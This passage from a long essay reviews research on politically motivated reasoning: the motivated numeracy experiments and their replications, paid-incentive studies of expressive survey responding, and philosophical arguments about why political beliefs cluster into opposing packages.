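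The 20-point increase that made the experiment famous had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 36. The top tenth of scorers was about 111 people, or about 14 in each group after dividing them among four versions and two political camps. Estimating from the trend across the whole sample helps, but the high end of that trend still depends on very few people.

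Kahan and colleagues argue that the pattern depends on when people stop thinking. A quick glance at the table gives the wrong answer. Numerate people who like that answer stop there, while those who dislike it look again and work out the percentages. Less numerate people may also want to look again, but they don't know what to calculate. This explains why skill made a difference when the right answer was welcome. It would not have if people had just given their side's answer without reading the numbers.

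*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this mechanism involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". It argues that the people who look again calculate honestly, and those who stop are merely careless. It concludes that the numeracy result supports identity-protective cognition less than Kahan thinks. That may be right about the psychology, but such selective checking would still make a person's beliefs less reliable. A shopkeeper who recounts the till only when it seems short will end up with skewed accounts, even if every count is honest.

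### Two findings and their replications

The experiment found partisan bias, meaning that people read the table more accurately when the right answer suits their politics. It also found that this bias grows with numeracy, which Kahan and colleagues call motivated numeracy. The first finding could easily be true without the second, and later studies have treated them very differently.

The first dispute began when Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave each student in their sample several problems of this type. The students generally read the tables in line with their politics, but the more numerate were no more likely to do so. Ballarini and Sloman wrote that they had "failed to replicate" Kahan's effect. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Failure of failure to replicate*, prints the emails that followed. Kahan complained that a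 study with so few people, and so little variety in their politics and numeracy, couldn't test the finding. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different word. Sloman first agreed that they hadn't failed to replicate any specific study, but then stood by the claim, saying they had expected to find Kahan's pattern and had found the opposite.

Brandt (2017) examined the design of Ballarini and Sloman's study and concluded that it provides little evidence either way. Ballarini and Sloman had 66 students, only 1 percent of them conservative, while Kahan had more than a thousand adults from across the country. Giving each student more problems makes it easier to compare problems, but it doesn't help compare more and less numerate people, or liberals and conservatives. Kahan and Ellen Peters made the same criticism in *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”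 are Greatly Exaggerated* and reported their own successful replication with 1,596 people.

Larger studies by other researchers have mostly found the bias, but not that it grows with numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, kept the four numbers but replaced the gun ban with a stricter policy on admitting immigrants, which the table showed either reducing or increasing radicalization. Their 746 participants, mostly British, first spent ten minutes researching the topic online. When the table showed that the strict policy worked, people with egalitarian values were less likely to read it correctly and people with hierarchical values were more likely to do so. The researchers found no sign that numeracy made this bias worse.

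However, they could have missed a small increase. They had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. By their own calculation, they could reliably detect an increase only if it was larger than the partisan bias itself. Their seven numeracy questions were also rather easy, with an average score of 5.4, so the test may not have separated good reasoners from very good ones.

Emil Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they like best. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) again found partisan bias, but it did not support the claim that numerate people are more biased. Some later researchers call it a failed replication and others a mixed result, depending on which finding they have in mind.

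The same confusion affects the overall count. In 2020 Connor and colleagues listed four earlier successes, including Kahan and Peters's own, three experiments on gun laws by Khanna and Sood, and an Australian study of climate change with 504 people. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted only one success by an independent team, the Australian study, along with six failures and three mixed results. They classed Connor's experiment as a failure because they were counting evidence that partisan bias grows with numeracy, although the experiment did find partisan bias.

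### The large American sample

Kahan and Peters had argued that replications might fail because they used convenient groups of volunteers instead of a sample that represents the country. Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet that objection. They used a panel that recruits randomly selected American households, and checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as the original study. Each person read a table about a policy on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same four numbers Kahan had used.

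People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, by almost the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics (estimated effects of 0.111 and 0.110). Among both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, more numerate people were no more biased than less numerate people.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was the reverse. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the middle of the numeracy scale, but by only 2 among those above it. This difference could be due to chance, since each topic had fewer than 500 people. Only taxation, of the five topics, gave a result at all like Kahan's, and that could also be due to chance.

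This is the strongest test so far, and its result is strong evidence against motivated numeracy. It also tested the prediction that most clearly distinguished Kahan's explanation from its rivals. The 9-point bias still needs an explanation, but several could account for it.

### Masks, lockdowns and a dry cough

The pandemic should have been a good place to find partisan bias, since Americans' views of masks and lockdowns split sharply by party. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on 1,500 Americans in the last week of October 2020, just before the presidential election. Each person read a skin-cream table and a table on one of five COVID-19 topics. The four political topics were masks, lockdowns, the side effects of a vaccine, and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. The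 fifth, meant to be neutral, was whether a dry cough was more common in COVID-19 patients than in flu patients.

Democrats and Republicans read every table about equally well, and this held at every level of numeracy. But people's existing beliefs about a topic seem to have mattered a great deal. When the numbers showed that a dry cough was more common in COVID-19 patients, 84 percent of people answered correctly. When the numbers showed the reverse, 91 percent answered incorrectly. Almost everyone had heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19, and they apparently gave that answer whatever the table showed.

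The finding of no partisan bias is a little less secure than it looks. Maguire and colleagues had to guess which answer each party would prefer, and they guessed that Democrats would be more inclined to see side effects in a vaccine developed under Trump. If they were wrong, bias on one topic could have canceled out bias on another in the combined analysis, but they also found no bias on any single topic. They excluded 681 people who failed attention checks, and those people might have leaned more on party loyalty. Stagnaro and colleagues list one other COVID-19 version of the experiment, by Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, which also found no increase in partisan bias with numeracy.

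### Doubting a surprising study

The dry cough example illustrates the main objection in principle to Kahan's design. Political opponents differ in their prior beliefs as well as their groups, so honest doubt can look like partisan bias. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection in 2019 about research on climate change, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised it in 2021 about the numeracy experiments.

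Suppose two people read about a new study that found handgun bans reduce crime. Neither cares what anyone else thinks. Both assume there is a 70 percent chance that the researchers did the study properly. A proper study finds the truth 90 percent of the time, and a botched one finds it half the time. The two people differ only in what they believed before reading about the study. The first thought it 80 percent likely that bans reduce crime, and the second thought it 20 percent likely.

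For the first person, a proper study had a 74 percent chance of producing this result (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). For the second, it had a 26 percent chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the study was done properly is now

First person: (0.7 × 0.74) ÷ (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.78

Second person: (0.7 × 0.26) ÷ (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.55

The first person now trusts the study more than before, and the second trusts it less. Both have reasoned correctly, and both have moved toward the study's conclusion, the first from 80 to 93 percent and the second from 20 to 47 percent. But a psychologist who asked them to rate the study would see each of them praise or criticize it according to whether they agreed with it, just as motivated reasoners would.

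Kahan's participants had an easier job, at least in principle. They only had to say what the numbers showed, and a person can think a study is worthless and still read its table correctly. Prior beliefs can get in all the same, because many people can't trust their own arithmetic. Suppose someone reads tables like this correctly 60 percent of the time, and expects before looking that there is an 80 percent chance the numbers will favor the ban. At first glance, the numbers seem to be against it. The chance that they really favor it is still

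(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so this person does well to ignore the first glance and answer that the ban worked. Someone with the same expectation who reads tables correctly 95 percent of the time should put that chance at only 17 percent, and trust the table.

On this account, partisan bias should shrink as people get better with numbers. It would grow only if numerate people had much firmer beliefs about guns or relied on their beliefs more. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand offered the second possibility as another explanation for Kahan's original result.

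### Can the two be separated?

Maguire and colleagues quote Kahan's reply that a person's group identity causes both their prior beliefs and their reading of new evidence. On this view, the two match because they share a cause, even if the person seems to be judging the evidence by their prior beliefs. Similarly, two thermometers in the same room agree although neither affects the other.

If that is right, adjusting for what people say they believed beforehand would remove part of the effect of identity along with the effect of prior belief. The opposite error is just as likely. Surveys measure prior beliefs only roughly, so an adjustment will leave some of their effect behind, and researchers will attribute it to identity.

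Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for people's prior beliefs about each topic anyway. After the adjustment, a politically welcome answer raised accuracy by 8.1 points, down from 9.3, and an answer that matched the person's prior belief raised it by a further 6 points. This is some evidence that politics has an effect beyond the specific belief, though the remaining political effect could also come from a poor measure of that belief. Stagnaro and colleagues interpret it as support for some kind of motivated processing.

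Kahan and colleagues' own data also contain a sign that prior beliefs affected people's answers. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely (±12) to read the gun table correctly when it showed that the ban had raised crime. Nobody had predicted this, but the researchers suggested that many people on both sides expected a gun ban to be ineffective.

Researchers can decide at random which table a person sees, but not whether the person is a Republican. Republicans and Democrats differ in what they have read, whom they trust and what they already think about guns, and any of these could change how they read a table. Cohen could assign party labels at random, but a label also carries information about the policy.

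Making the arithmetic easier could help distinguish between two explanations for the bias. If people fall back on their beliefs because the calculation is hard, the bias should shrink when someone else does it for them. If they are protecting their identity, they still have as much reason to avoid an unwelcome answer, although an obvious answer may be harder to avoid.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tried this in Britain with a table on whether relaxed rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for extremism. In the first experiment, 974 people answered once, then saw the table again with a written explanation of how to work out the percentages. The bias shrank only slightly. In the second, with 1,004 people, the researchers printed the percentages in the table, and the bias fell substantially. Many people in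 the first experiment had probably skipped the explanation.

This fits the idea that people lean on their beliefs when the numbers are too much work. But Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues that used tables with a much clearer difference between the two rows, such as 20 against 10 in one row and 15 against 15 in the other. People read these tables more accurately, but the bias stayed almost as large. They still had to realize that they should compare proportions, which seems to be the step most people miss.

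In Gustafsson's first experiment, the most numerate participants were right 88.5 percent of the time about the skin cream but only 68.3 percent of the time about the prayer rooms. The least numerate did about equally badly on both. So a political topic can make skilled people do worse without making them more partisan than everyone else, perhaps because they already have an answer and see no reason to keep calculating.

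Which account is right may not matter much for explaining why opinions cluster. If a voter's prior belief about guns came from a party leader, honest reasoning from that belief will preserve the party's influence long after the voter has forgotten the leader's speech. The two accounts do imply different remedies. If people disagree because of their prior beliefs, clearer evidence should bring them together, though slowly. If they are protecting an identity, Kahan and colleagues think that better evidence and education won't be enough, and that the issue has to stop being a sign of which group a person belongs to. The experiments also can't show whether people who gave their side's answer believed it, a question researchers have studied by paying people to be accurate.

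### Whether one side is worse

The largest comparison of bias in liberals and conservatives, a 2019 meta-analysis of 51 experiments by the psychologist Peter Ditto and colleagues, found almost no difference between them. In a typical experiment, people judged the same information in two versions, one that favored their side and one that favored the other, and the difference between the judgments measured their bias. The correlation between how welcome the information was and how favorably people judged it was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. If only one side distorted evidence, the other could worry much less about its own package of opinions.

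Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this doesn't show the two sides are equally biased. They pointed out that experiments of this kind often can't distinguish bias from reasonable reliance on prior beliefs, a problem that also affects Kahan's table. Equal averages can also hide a difference if the researchers chose issues on which both sides happened to be sensitive.

The numeracy experiments give some support to Ditto's conclusion. Washburn and Skitka (2018), whose study Connor and colleagues summarize, tested 1,347 Americans and found the bias among both liberals and conservatives on gun control, health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. In Britain, Gustafsson and colleagues compared people at opposite ends of a right-wing authoritarianism scale, which measures traditionalism and support for strict authority. On their first attempt at the prayer-room table, people at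 the low end were right 71 percent of the time when the numbers showed extremism falling and 52 percent when they showed it rising. People at the high end were right 54 percent of the time when extremism rose and 31 percent when it fell. The gaps, 18 and 23 points, are similar in size and opposite in direction.

Those figures come from only 323 of the 974 participants, because the rest were too close to the middle of the scale to be included. In the same experiment, people at the authoritarian end were right 68 percent of the time over both attempts when the skin cream had reduced rashes, but 36 percent of the time when it had made them worse. Nobody has a political stake in skin cream, so a gap of that size should make readers cautious about the political gaps too.

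Even if the two sides are equally biased, they may not be equally accurate. Across the whole British experiment, people at the low end of the scale were right 68 percent of the time and people at the high end 48 percent. In Connor's European sample, people with egalitarian or communal values did better on the numeracy test than people with hierarchical or individualist ones. In Kahan's American sample, the conservative half scored higher, by about a third of a question.

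## Paying partisans for correct answers

Between 1980 and 1988, under Ronald Reagan, unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1 to 5.5 percent. In a 1988 national survey, over 80 percent of strong Republicans said unemployment had gotten better, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did. In 1996, when the president was a Democrat and the budget deficit was falling fast, 39 percent of Democrats noticed the improvement, compared with 25 percent of Republicans.

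These people may have believed what they said, because they had read the evidence with a bias or heard only their own side's version. But a Democrat who knew that unemployment had fallen might also have said otherwise to avoid giving Reagan credit. That would be expressive responding, and one way to look for it is to pay people for correct answers, so that giving an answer they know is wrong loses them money.

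### A dollar or two for the right answer

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested payments for correct answers on two national samples, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one group earned $2 for each, and another read an appeal, partly in red type, to be as accurate as possible. Time limits made it hard to look up answers.

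George W. Bush was president during both studies, so on most questions a mistake flattered a Republican's party if it made conditions look too good and a Democrat's party if it made them look too bad. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that were flattering mistakes minus the percentage that were unflattering ones. Across the two studies, paying for correct answers cut this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1.

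| Answers in 2008 | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flattering to own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Wrong, unflattering to own party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias | 9.9 points | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |

The appeal worked about as well as the money, though it cost nothing. These estimates are rough. Payment produced a 5.4-point drop across the two studies, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 10 points. In 2008, the incentives had only about half as much effect on another random group, which saw President Bush's name in every question, though that difference could be due to chance.

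*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports similar experiments, one in a large internet survey in 2008 and one on Mechanical Turk in 2012. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, some participants could also earn money by answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further.

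A simplified version of their model explains why the extra payment matters. Suppose a person gets satisfaction worth *c* from giving the party's answer, and a correct answer pays *v*. The person thinks the party's answer has a probability *p* of being right and the likeliest alternative a probability *q*. Giving the party's answer is worth more if

*c* + *p*·*v* > *q*·*v*

Without payment, any satisfaction from giving the party's answer is enough to make someone choose it. Now suppose that satisfaction, *c*, is worth 10 cents and the payment for a correct answer, *v*, is a dollar. Someone who thinks the alternative is 70 percent likely and the party's answer 30 percent likely will give the alternative, which is worth 70 cents against 40. But someone who thinks all five options are equally likely will still choose the party's answer, which is worth 30 cents against 20, and raising the payment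 for a correct answer won't change that. This person will choose "don't know" if it pays 35 cents.

So part of the partisan gap probably came from people who were aware that they didn't know the answer. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

### An accountant, a nurse and a bus driver

The gap between partisans' answers can shrink when people try to be accurate, even if they were sincere before. Suppose a survey in 2004 asks three Democrats for the unemployment rate. The accountant remembers the figure from the news but gives a higher one to make Bush look bad. The nurse doesn't know the figure and guesses high, reasoning that things must be going badly under a Republican. The bus driver could recall that the local factory has been hiring, but gives the first high number that comes to mind.

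Money might lead the accountant to tell the truth, the nurse to distrust the partisan rule of thumb, and the bus driver to think longer, but a survey would record the same change in all three cases. In *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Lenz (2019) distinguish insincere answers from "congenial inference", which describes the nurse's reasoning and can also cover the bus driver's.

The difference matters when they vote. The accountant knows the true figure and can use it. The nurse will probably reason as in an unpaid survey, so a paid answer may be a worse guide to the nurse's political judgment than an unpaid one.

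Prior and colleagues' results are mixed evidence on whether partisans knowingly give wrong answers. Incentives reduced bias among people who knew more about politics but not among those who knew little, as one would expect if the knowledgeable had been holding back the truth. But if most people were like the accountant, the appeal should have produced more correct answers, and it hardly did. People mostly replaced mistakes that flattered their party with mistakes that didn't, which looks more like a change in how they guessed than a decision to report what they knew.

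*Less Partisan but No More Competent*, by Graham and Yair, reports a similar pattern in four surveys with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Participants classified statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the United States" as facts or opinions, regardless of whether they were true. Partisans tend to call statements they like facts and statements they dislike opinions. Some participants could first say whether they agreed with the statement or thought it accurate, so they no longer needed the fact-or-opinion question to express that view. Graham and Yair estimate that such expressive responding had inflated the partisan gap by 50 to 60 percent in the United States and about 30 percent in Israel.

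Yet paying people didn't make their answers significantly more accurate. Without payment, some had given wrong answers despite knowing the right ones, but others had given right answers without knowing they were right. For example, a Republican who calls "abortions should be legal in most cases" an opinion just to express disagreement gives the right answer by accident, and may get it wrong when answering sincerely.

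### Two photographs of a crowd

Insincerity is easier to detect if the question is so simple that nobody needs to guess. Donald Trump claimed that the crowd at his 2017 inauguration was bigger than Obama's in 2009, although photographs showed the opposite. Schaffner and Luks (2018) used this dispute to create such a question in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* According to IFLScience's *Trump supporters and the emperor's new crowd size*, they showed 1,388 Americans two pictures of the National Mall within days of Trump's inauguration. The pictures were taken from almost the same angle and labeled only A and B. One showed people filling nearly the whole Mall, and the other showed large empty spaces.

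Some participants had to say which of two photographs showed more people. Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* reports that one in seven Trump supporters chose the emptier one, compared with about 4 percent of Democrats. Poor memory and partisan guessing can't explain this difference, because the photographs were on the screen. At least some of these Trump supporters must have given an answer they could see was false.

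The figure of one in seven comes from an unusually vivid case and doesn't carry over to other questions. People who hadn't heard about the dispute had no reason to give a false answer, and some who would exaggerate unemployment might be unwilling to deny what they could see in a picture. PsyPost's *Expressive responding political partisanship can lead to willful disregard for facts* (2024) describes a replication by Ross and Levy, published in 2023, in which Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to choose the wrong picture. The effect was smaller than in the original, as one would expect so long after the event.

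Researchers can also check partisans' answers against official records. After Republican politicians attacked voting by mail in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared the answers with the state's data. A sizable share of Republicans who usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person. A few may have forgotten, but someone who had voted by mail in several elections in a row is unlikely to make that mistake.

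### How much of the gap survives

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, found much more real disagreement than the first payment experiments had suggested. Their participants could look for information before answering each question, and some of them earned money for correct answers. The payments narrowed the gap between the parties only modestly and didn't change which sources people on each side chose. More evenhanded reasoning might also have led people to sources less friendly to their own party, so the small part of the gap that disappeared probably came from insincere answers, and most of the rest probably reflected real beliefs.

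Peterson cautions in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) that gaps might shrink more on topics where being wrong has serious consequences. The pandemic seemed to be such a topic, but *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, a follow-up survey from July 2020, found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the virus just as much when wrong answers cost them money. The gap was smaller among people who worried about catching the virus but larger among the elderly, who were in the most danger.

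*Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham 2026) reanalyzes the raw data from 44 U.S. studies. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 19 percent of the answer scale in ordinary conditions and 14 percent when researchers tried to discourage expressive responding, a reduction of about a quarter. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third, more than most methods did, so the two experiments from 2015 found unusually large effects.

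Graham also tested two predictions that the insincere and partisan-guess readings share. Strong partisans should change their answers more than weak ones, because they care more about their side, and educated people more than others, because they know better which answer helps it. Neither prediction held up. The results weaken the support for both explanations, but they don't contradict the 2015 experiment's finding about political knowledge, since education is only a rough measure of it.

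Even the average of a quarter could be too low, because a weak incentive may not remove all insincerity, or too high, because payment can also make people look up answers or guess what the researchers want to hear. In one design, researchers mention the payment only after people have read the question and begun to form an answer, so the money should mainly affect whether they report it honestly. This works only once per person, because after the first question people expect to be paid.

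The partisan gap that remains after payment fits elite cueing well. A voter who learned from trusted politicians that the economy was collapsing will say so even when paid to answer correctly. Identity-protective cognition is also compatible with the gap, since a small payment can't undo years of selective news reading.

### Belief in a stolen election

Paying for correct answers fails to reveal what people believe when the two sides don't trust the same authorities. A Republican who thinks officials falsified the 2020 presidential election won't expect a university researcher to agree, and may give the researcher's answer to earn the money. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) therefore tried several other methods in four Mechanical Turk surveys with a total of 13,897 responses.

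The researchers first asked some people to set their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. On a scale from 0 (Joe Biden would definitely have won anyway) to 1 (Biden definitely won through fraud), Republicans averaged 0.40 with or without this request. They averaged 0.42 with a more strongly worded version, which added that people sometimes choose answers they don't really believe.

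Graham and Yair also used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with. One random group's list includes the claim about fraud and the other's leaves it out. If the averages were 2.3 with the claim and 2.0 without it, about 30 percent of people would believe the claim, but nobody would have had to admit it. The method found no sign of expressive responding, and Graham's later review found none in any of the list experiments it covered. Anonymity may not help much if people give partisan answers for their own satisfaction.

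The researchers also let participants bet on whether Trump would be president on a date his allies had predicted. His allies had said that proof of fraud would keep him in office, and later that it would return him to office in August 2021. Participants couldn't look up the answer, and the outcome didn't depend on any researcher's opinion. About 80 percent of the Republicans who said in November 2020 that he would overturn the result appeared to be sincere, as did over 90 percent of those who predicted in July 2021 that he would return.

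People can sincerely hold a belief without being confident in it. About half of those who endorsed the fraud claim were confident it was true, and the rest only thought it more likely than not. The participants weren't a representative sample, so the experiments are better evidence that people who endorsed the claim believed it than of how many Americans believed it.

Other recent work also finds that people answer sincerely rather than just to support their party. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern's CCPP, describes a study in which R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Erik Nisbet interviewed the same people eight times during and after the 2020 campaign. They invented false stories that nobody could have heard before, some critical of each side. People who were answering just to support their party should have claimed to believe the invented stories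 about the opposing side much more often than those about their own. On the whole, people treated the two kinds alike.

Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports another study by Graham, in which the parties' differing views of the economy after the 2024 election seem to have been sincere. But Graham's review found some of its strongest evidence of expressive responding on economic conditions, so how much of it occurs may vary between elections or ways of asking.

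### Opinions with no answer key

Most surveys that show clustering ask about policies and morals, where researchers have no correct answers to pay for. They can still ask people to be honest or run a list experiment. Graham mentions a list experiment by Heide-Jørgensen in which conservatives were more likely to support progressive taxation than when they were asked directly. This suggests that their private opinions were less conservative than their public ones, but it is one result on one issue, and nobody has measured how much of the agreement on policy among a party's supporters is cheering.

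The estimates from factual questions allow a rough guess at how strongly people's private opinions correlate. Suppose two opinions each correlate with party at 0.5 and with each other at 0.4, about what Cullen found among people paid to answer questions online. If a quarter of the gap between the parties on each issue were cheering, and nothing changed within the parties, private opinions would correlate at about 0.33. If half of the gap were cheering, they would correlate at about 0.26. In both cases private opinions would still cluster, though less than the answers people give.

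Cheering on moral questions could be rarer than this, because people have less reason to misstate a view they hold strongly. It could also be more common, because nobody can check whether they mean what they say. The first American payment experiment dates from 2004, so researchers cannot tell how much of the weak clustering that Converse found, or of the growth in clustering since, reflects a change in people's willingness to cheer.

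Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, doubt that these findings are reassuring. They think the evidence for insincere answers on divisive subjects is limited and ambiguous, and that an insincere partisan may behave much like a sincere one. Someone who only pretends to think an election was stolen may still support the politicians who say so, out of the same loyalty that prompted the pretense. Graham replies that a person who doesn't believe something shouldn't count as a believer, however they vote. Malka and Adelman's point may be more useful for predicting elections, but whether a party's supporters actually hold its views matters a great deal when judging whether they provide independent evidence that those views are correct. Many of Bullock's participants admitted that they didn't know the answer when they were offered money for saying so.

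## What membership in a cluster says about being right

Suppose a voter sincerely holds all of their party's positions and would stand by them even with money at stake. The voter then learns that people who hold one of these positions usually hold the others, and that millions of people hold the opposite set. This is higher-order evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether it should make the voter more or less confident.

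### The case against both packages

Huemer (2016), in *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, argues that good judgment could explain why one group's opinions cluster, but not why an opposing group's do too. If liberals are good at finding the truth, that could explain why the same people hold liberal views on affirmative action, abortion, welfare and capital punishment. It wouldn't explain why many other people hold the opposite view on all four. Joshi developed this into a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows.

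1. Two camps give opposite answers to many orthogonal questions.
2. If one camp is right about nearly all of them, the other is wrong about nearly all of them.
3. Ignorance can't explain so many errors, since people who guess get about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right.
4. No believable psychology would lead people to the wrong answer on one unrelated question after another.
5. So probably neither camp is right about nearly all of them.
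6. So people who hold a whole package should be less confident in it.

Joshi compares politics with a hard physics quiz given to the general public. The physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would scatter. With only one cluster, the physicists could ignore the disagreement. On ten yes-or-no questions, only about one guesser in 1,024 would get everything wrong, so guessing couldn't explain a large second group that gave the opposite answer to the physicists every time. Joshi calls such a group anti-reliable, as opposed to merely unreliable.

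Joshi's argument doesn't assume that the two camps are equally wise or have seen the same evidence, unlike the familiar philosophical problem of how to respond when an equally careful and well-informed person disagrees with you. A liberal may think conservatives judge political questions badly and still need to explain why their mistakes follow such a consistent pattern. Joshi accepts that one side could simply be unlucky, or have several biases that all happen to mislead it, but thinks it more likely that both sides get their sets of views from something other than the truth.

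Huemer gives another reason for doubt in *The clustering of political beliefs* (2008), a blog copy of an earlier version of the argument. People who believe in animal rights take a broad view of which beings have rights, so they should be more likely than others to oppose abortion, but Huemer observes that they are less likely to. A ban on abortion restricts what a pregnant woman may do with her own body and a ban on fur farming doesn't, which weakens the example. Someone could grant rights to both animals and fetuses and still oppose only the abortion ban. It would be odd, though, if careful reasoning made people who hold one belief less likely to hold the other.

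Verlan Lewis and Hyrum Lewis argue in a 2022 book that no principle unites the left or the right, so neither party has a monopoly on truth. *Democrats and Republicans are not Polarized on a Left-Right Spectrum* (Lewis 2025) illustrates this with two Republican candidates. Commentators place Donald Trump on the far right, so if "the right" were a single philosophy, he should have held stronger versions of Mitt Romney's moderately conservative views. Instead he rejected the Iraq War and refused to cut Social Security and Medicare, and many Republican voters changed their positions to match.

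The lack of a common principle doesn't by itself show that each party is wrong about some things. The physics quiz also covers unrelated topics, and good physicists get every question right. To show that each party is wrong about some things, Lewis and Lewis need something like Joshi's extra steps, or evidence about how the parties formed their positions.

### Could one mistake explain everything?

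An engineer who thinks the moon's gravity is 2.62 meters per second squared, rather than 1.62, will get one landing calculation after another wrong. Joshi accepts that a core error can likewise make someone wrong about many political questions. Suppose the state should pay for social welfare, and Bob, a libertarian, thinks it shouldn't. Bob will be wrong about health spending, unemployment insurance and housing subsidies, but those questions are related.

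The questions that divide the parties may also all be related at a deeper level. Econlib's *Holcombe, Sowell, and Tim Urban's Ladder* describes two proposals of this kind. Thomas Sowell traces political disagreement to a "constrained" and an "unconstrained" vision, which he later called tragic and utopian. George Lakoff traces it to beliefs about the family, with conservatives thinking of a strict father and liberals of a nurturing parent. If either proposal is right, a single mistake could make a whole camp wrong on all of these questions.

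Joshi's best reply is that a principle gives no policy until someone adds facts. Someone who believes that helping people matters more the worse off they are could reject parts of the liberal package that this principle might seem to support. They could oppose a higher minimum wage because they think it would put unskilled workers out of work, oppose racial preferences in admissions because they think these harm the students they are meant to help, and want immigration limits that favor Ethiopians over much richer Mexicans. Joshi doesn't endorse these claims, but each is open to debate, and the truth of one is little evidence for or against the others.

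Some issues probably are connected. Joshi allows that religion may link abortion and same-sex marriage, and Lewis, in a reply to questions about the book *The Myth of Left and Right*, grants that support for free markets at home goes naturally with support for free trade. But if nine issues came down to five unrelated principles, a partisan would still have to explain why the other side was wrong about all five. Someone who guessed would get nine unrelated issues all wrong once in 512 tries, five principles all wrong once in 32, and a single principle wrong half the time. Each real connection weakens Joshi's argument, but the argument fails completely only if a single principle underlies all the issues, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that cultural and economic conservatism don't go together in most countries.

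Joshi considers several general weaknesses that could also make one camp anti-reliable. Lower intelligence would lead people to guess rather than to be consistently wrong. Distrust of experts could make them consistently wrong, and conservatives do distrust climate scientists. But conservatives' views on economic policy often match economists' better than liberals' do, and liberals are more likely to believe in astrology.

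Joshi finds the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations more promising. According to Haidt, liberals respond mainly to harm and unfairness, while conservatives also respond strongly to loyalty, authority and sanctity. If those three concerns mislead people, they could give conservatives the wrong views on immigration, marriage and abortion all at once. If they help people recognize moral truths, liberals could miss several. Partisans would still have to show which is the case. Joshi also suspects that the wording of Haidt's questionnaire produces this difference. For example, it measures concern for sanctity with a question about chastity, but liberals may feel just as strongly about the purity of the environment.

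### How people can be wrong about everything without liking falsehood

Step 4 is the weakest in the argument. People can be wrong on a range of issues without being drawn to falsehood, for instance if they reject whatever their opponents believe. Bendor (2025), in *The Cognitive Complexity of Ideologies and the Ambitious Aspirations of Ideologists*, argues that most people reason about politics in terms of friends and foes, because mastering a real ideology takes specialist effort. If one camp happened to be right on ten issues, people who opposed whatever it supported would be wrong on all ten.

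Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated truth-seeking agents and found something similar in one version of the simulation. There, an agent who distrusts a reporter enough becomes less inclined to believe what the report describes, so accurate reports from the other camp push the agent further into error. With or without this reaction, the share of true beliefs in the population fell as distrust increased, and in the split communities the share of agents holding the false belief rose toward half.

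The simulation gives partisans little reason to think their camp is right, however. When a new question came up after two camps had formed, chance decided which camp got the answer right. If chance decided ten such questions independently, with even odds each time, a given camp would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all ten, and would usually be right about four, five or six.

Perfectly rational people can also move apart on several issues at once, even if they receive the same public information, as *Bayesian Polarization* shows. Here is a simple case. Ann is 80 percent sure that carbon taxes work and 60 percent sure that gun control works. Ben gives these claims 20 and 40 percent. Both treat the claims as unrelated until they learn, from a source they trust, that either both are true or both are false. By Bayes' theorem, their confidence in both claims becomes

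Ann: (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.86

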